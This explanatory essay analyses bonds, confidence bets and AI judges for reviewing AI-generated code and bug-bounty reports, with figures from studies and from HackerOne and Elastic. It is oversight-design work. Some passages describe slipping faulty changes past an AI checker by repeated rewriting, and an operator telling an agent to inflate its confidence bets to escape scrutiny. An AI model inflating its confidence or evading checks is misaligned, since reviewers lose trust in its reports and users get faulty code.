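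Offering a model money, or threatening to take it away, doesn't reliably improve its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), threatening Mistral 7B, a small model, with a loss of money made its answers 4% longer but no better, and offering it money made them slightly worse. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models writing tasks that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as whose lives it would save. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcome the model had been promised, and the models did not reliably do better work for outcomes they preferred.

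A penalty can also seem like a price. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a well-known study in which daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late because they now felt entitled to. An agent told that a defective change costs $100 might likewise conclude that its operator is willing to pay that amount.

None of these experiments tested a refundable deposit on work that a model had submitted for review. Until someone tests this, a project should assume that a bond influences the operator's behavior and should not rely on it to change the model's.

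### A bet as a measure of confidence

A stake may still reveal a model's confidence in its own answer. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked models to make predictions and, in some runs, to bet a fictional currency on them. Accuracy was only slightly higher with bets, at 81.5%, and the increase was not statistically significant. But predictions with bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for bets under 1,000 coins.

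A project could ask each agent for such a bet and have reviewers start with the changes that have the smallest bets. This would work only while agents had no reason to exaggerate their confidence. Because the coins are fictional, an operator who wanted less scrutiny would tell the agent to bet the maximum every time. The method is safer inside an organisation that runs its own agents and wants to know which of their changes to read.

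### Collateral in markets of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes bonds for markets in which AI agents hire each other. An agent would have to place a bond in escrow before accepting a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would automatically go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

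The overseer's accuracy matters when forfeiture is automatic. If it judged 2% of sound work faulty, a $5,000 bond would cost honest operators an average of $100 per task. Paying the forfeited bond to the injured party compensates them, but it also gives customers a reason to complain about sound work.

Each agent, and any agent it helped create, would need a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner. Without this rule, an operator could let one agent lose its reputation and start again with another. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for.

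*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses who should be liable when something goes wrong and lists seven possible causes of harm: faults in the underlying model, faults in the software around it, bad input data, malicious requests, attacks by other agents, misalignment that develops as agents interact, and faulty safeguards. A bond can encourage an operator to improve the software, the data and the safeguards. It does much less to reduce faults in a model that another company trained, unless the operator can recover the loss from that company or switch to a better model.

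When several agents cause harm together, the paper proposes treating them as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This avoids a long argument over which agent made the decisive mistake. But someone still has to own the entity's assets, or there will be nothing to pay the victim with. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilot projects before anyone uses such markets widely.

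### What happens when a check costs $1

AI can also act as the challenger. In the inspection game, the share of deliberately faulty changes is proportional to the cost of a check. Lowering that cost from $20 to $1 would reduce deliberate faults in the hypothetical project from nine a week to about one every two weeks. Shi and Joo expect the cost of finding errors to keep falling towards zero as models improve, which would make their system of bonds and challenges steadily more effective.

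This assumes that a check always reveals the fault. If a check reveals it only with probability d, the fault rate is 1/d times as high, and no amount of checking deters cheating unless

d > G/(G + S),

where G is the submitter's gain from cheating and S is the stake. For a $500 gain and a $4,500 stake, d has to exceed 10%. If checkers can see only 5% of such faults, a submitter who cheats makes an average of $250 per change even when someone checks every one.

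A checker that finds 95% of ordinary bugs may find almost none of the deliberate ones, because the attacker can use it too. Suppose each check costs $1, and an attacker rewrites a faulty change until it passes, with a 5% chance for each version. The attacker needs 20 attempts on average, or $20, to produce a fault that the project's challengers will miss if they use the same model in the same way.

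### Shared blind spots

Honest submitters can run into the same problem by accident. If one model writes a change, challenges it and judges the dispute, a mistake about how a function works can go undetected at all three stages. The table shows the share of faults that all the checkers miss when each checker alone misses 10%. In the middle column, half of each checker's misses are faults that no copy of the model can detect.

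| Checkers | Misses are independent | Half the misses are shared | All the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost none | 5.0% | 10% |

Shi and Joo suggest as a rule of thumb that more bonded verifiers make a system safer, but they also require verifiers not to share assumptions that hide errors. The table shows that this requirement matters more than the number of verifiers, because going from three checkers to ten achieves almost nothing when half the misses are shared. Companies that use different models may still miss the same errors, since the models may have learned from much of the same data. In Baumann and colleagues' study of conference reviews, scores from agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude agreed with each other much more than with people's scores.

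Bonds can make review worse when the AI judge has the same blind spot as the AI systems that submit and challenge. A person who notices the fault has to stake money on convincing a judge that can't detect it. After losing a few deposits, the people whose objections are most valuable will stop objecting.

A test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion avoids much of this. XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws, reported 285 vulnerabilities and became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to confirming findings with deterministic checks instead of trusting a language model. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reports that the platform received more than 1,100 reports from such autonomous agents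 in one reporting period, and nearly half were valid. That is about twice the share of findings HackerOne confirmed as exploitable across all submissions in March 2026.

These checks work best for flaws that someone can demonstrate with a successful attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that the code is safe.

### An AI judge that people can pay to contest

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a betting market in which an AI judge rules first and people can stake money against its rulings. The paper's main example is a bet on which of several language models is best at some task. Traders can bet on the winner, submit test questions with answers, or both. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, it picks the winner by a lottery weighted towards models that answered more of them correctly.

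The market rewards each trader for improving on the previous forecast. If the previous trader gave the eventual winner a probability of q₀ and the next trader gives it q₁, the next trader receives

β₁ ln q₁ − β₀ ln q₀,

where β sets the size of the payments and falls from β₀ to β₁ when the trader adds good evidence. Suppose two models are level at 50% and a useful question lowers β from $100 to $95. Someone who submits the question without changing the forecast earns $3.47. If the forecast were already 90% for one model, the same contribution would earn $1.63 on average. The market therefore pays more for evidence when the outcome is uncertain.

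Since the questions decide who wins, traders have a reason to submit false or irrelevant ones. The judge, a leading language model, accepts or rejects each question and gives its reasons. Anyone can dispute the ruling during a fixed period. If several people want to dispute it, they bid for the right by offering stakes, and the winner writes a counter-argument. The same judge reads the counter-argument and rules again. If the judge reverses its decision, the disputer recovers the stake and earns a small reward from the platform's fees. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

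With a $100 stake and a $10 reward, a dispute is profitable only if the judge has more than a 91% chance of reversing its ruling. Even if the ruling is wrong, the disputer would lose $67 on average if the judge had only a 30% chance of reversing it. Someone with a large bet on the outcome might dispute the ruling anyway, but a trader who benefits from the mistake might outbid them and deliberately write a weak argument.

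The scoring method adds to the judge's burden. A question's score is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With ten models, a question that only one answers correctly scores 9, while one that five answer correctly scores 1. A question with a wrong answer in its key can also score 9 if only one model makes the same mistake.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure, though they expect better models to make fewer errors. They rejected peer prediction because the people judging the evidence might also have bets on the result. A human adjudicator with no bets would avoid that problem and wouldn't share all of the model's blind spots. The stake would still be useful because it would limit how many rulings the adjudicator had to read.

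### Automated triage in practice

Bug bounty platforms already let AI make some of these decisions. At HackerOne, agents now process close to 50% of all reports, according to Lee. They close reports that clearly are spam, duplicate another report, fall out of scope or describe no real flaw. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts but doesn't give error rates. If the researcher comments on an automatically closed report, it goes to a person.

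Such an appeal is free, which is fair to researchers but easy to abuse, since an AI can write a comment on every closure. If agents closed 500 reports and submitters contested 5% of them, people would need about 12 hours to review the appeals at half an hour each. If submitters contested all of them, the review would take 250 hours. A small deposit for each appeal, refunded unless the objection is groundless, would apply the stake at the step that needs scarce human attention. Submitters whose reports the AI handled correctly would not have to pay a deposit.

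Elastic keeps a person in charge of every decision. Its *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that handles a typical report for about $2. The system first analyses each report, which costs $0.50 to $1.15, and rejects roughly 70%. It then tries to reproduce some of the others on a temporary machine, for another $0.80 to $4.90 each. The company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. At about $2 each, the system could handle them all for less than $3,000, while an engineer reading them at 30 to 60 minutes each would need at least 695 hours.

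The system's decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. Most reports are invalid, which makes a high match rate easier to reach. If 75% were invalid, a program that rejected everything would match the engineers 75% of the time. On a smaller sample that Elastic used to refine the system, engineers had also accepted 68% of the reports it accepted. The other 32% would have wasted some of an engineer's time. Rejecting a real flaw is more dangerous, and the overall match rate doesn't show how often that happens.

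Elastic has a second AI assess each report before showing it the first one's analysis. This caught problems such as exaggerated severity in about 15% of cases. But both use Claude, so the second may miss some of the same problems. HackenProof, another bug bounty platform, also recommends that most programmes use AI for the first pass and have analysts confirm every decision.

### What remains for human reviewers

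People still have to hear appeals, judge unusual or dangerous cases and decide what a project wants. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI overseers flag problems and automated adjudicators freeze accounts or transactions while they gather evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

Under that arrangement, a fault that every AI misses never reaches the experts, so people need to audit a random sample of the cases that AI considered easy. If agents have closed 1,000 reports, checking 100 of them takes about 50 hours. If 2% of the closures were wrong, the auditors should find about two errors, enough to show that there is a problem but not to measure the error rate precisely.

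The auditors should reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. Elastic found that the biggest source of incorrect triage, for both people and AI, was accepting a report's framing of the problem. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the report's language without checking it. A reviewer who starts with a confident AI summary could easily make the same mistake.

### If AI review becomes cheap enough

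Better AI review will largely remove the need for bonds that ration attention. In the earlier example of a $1,000 reward for a report worth $1,500 to the company, the right deposit was $110 when review cost $50. If review costs $2, the deposit falls to about $3, which is hardly worth collecting. But if 30% of reports still need $50 of an engineer's time after the AI has read them, the average cost is $17 and the deposit should be about $34.

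Even when AI makes review cheap, someone has to pay for the reviewer's mistakes. If an AI reviewer accepts a change that leaks customers' data, the customers need compensation, and someone needs a reason to prevent the next leak. Under HackerOne's code of conduct, researchers are responsible for what they submit, even if a tool wrote it. The same principle could apply to reviewers. A platform that closes reports automatically could pay the researcher $50 whenever a person reverses the decision. If 2% of closures were wrong and researchers successfully contested all of them, the platform would pay an average of $1 per closed report, which would give it a reason to improve its AI.

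A bond is only one way to impose this liability. A large company can sign a contract and pay any damages later, and *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts and regulators can already act against the organisations that run agents. A bond is more useful when the operator is anonymous, abroad or likely to disappear.

Shared blind spots make such promises harder to keep. Suppose a company's AI reviews code for 1,000 projects, each with a 1% chance a year of a mistake that costs $50,000. The expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the mistakes are independent, a reserve of $1 million will almost always be enough. If they all come from the same blind spot, most years will have no claims, but each year there is a 1% chance that every project will have one and the company will owe $50 million.
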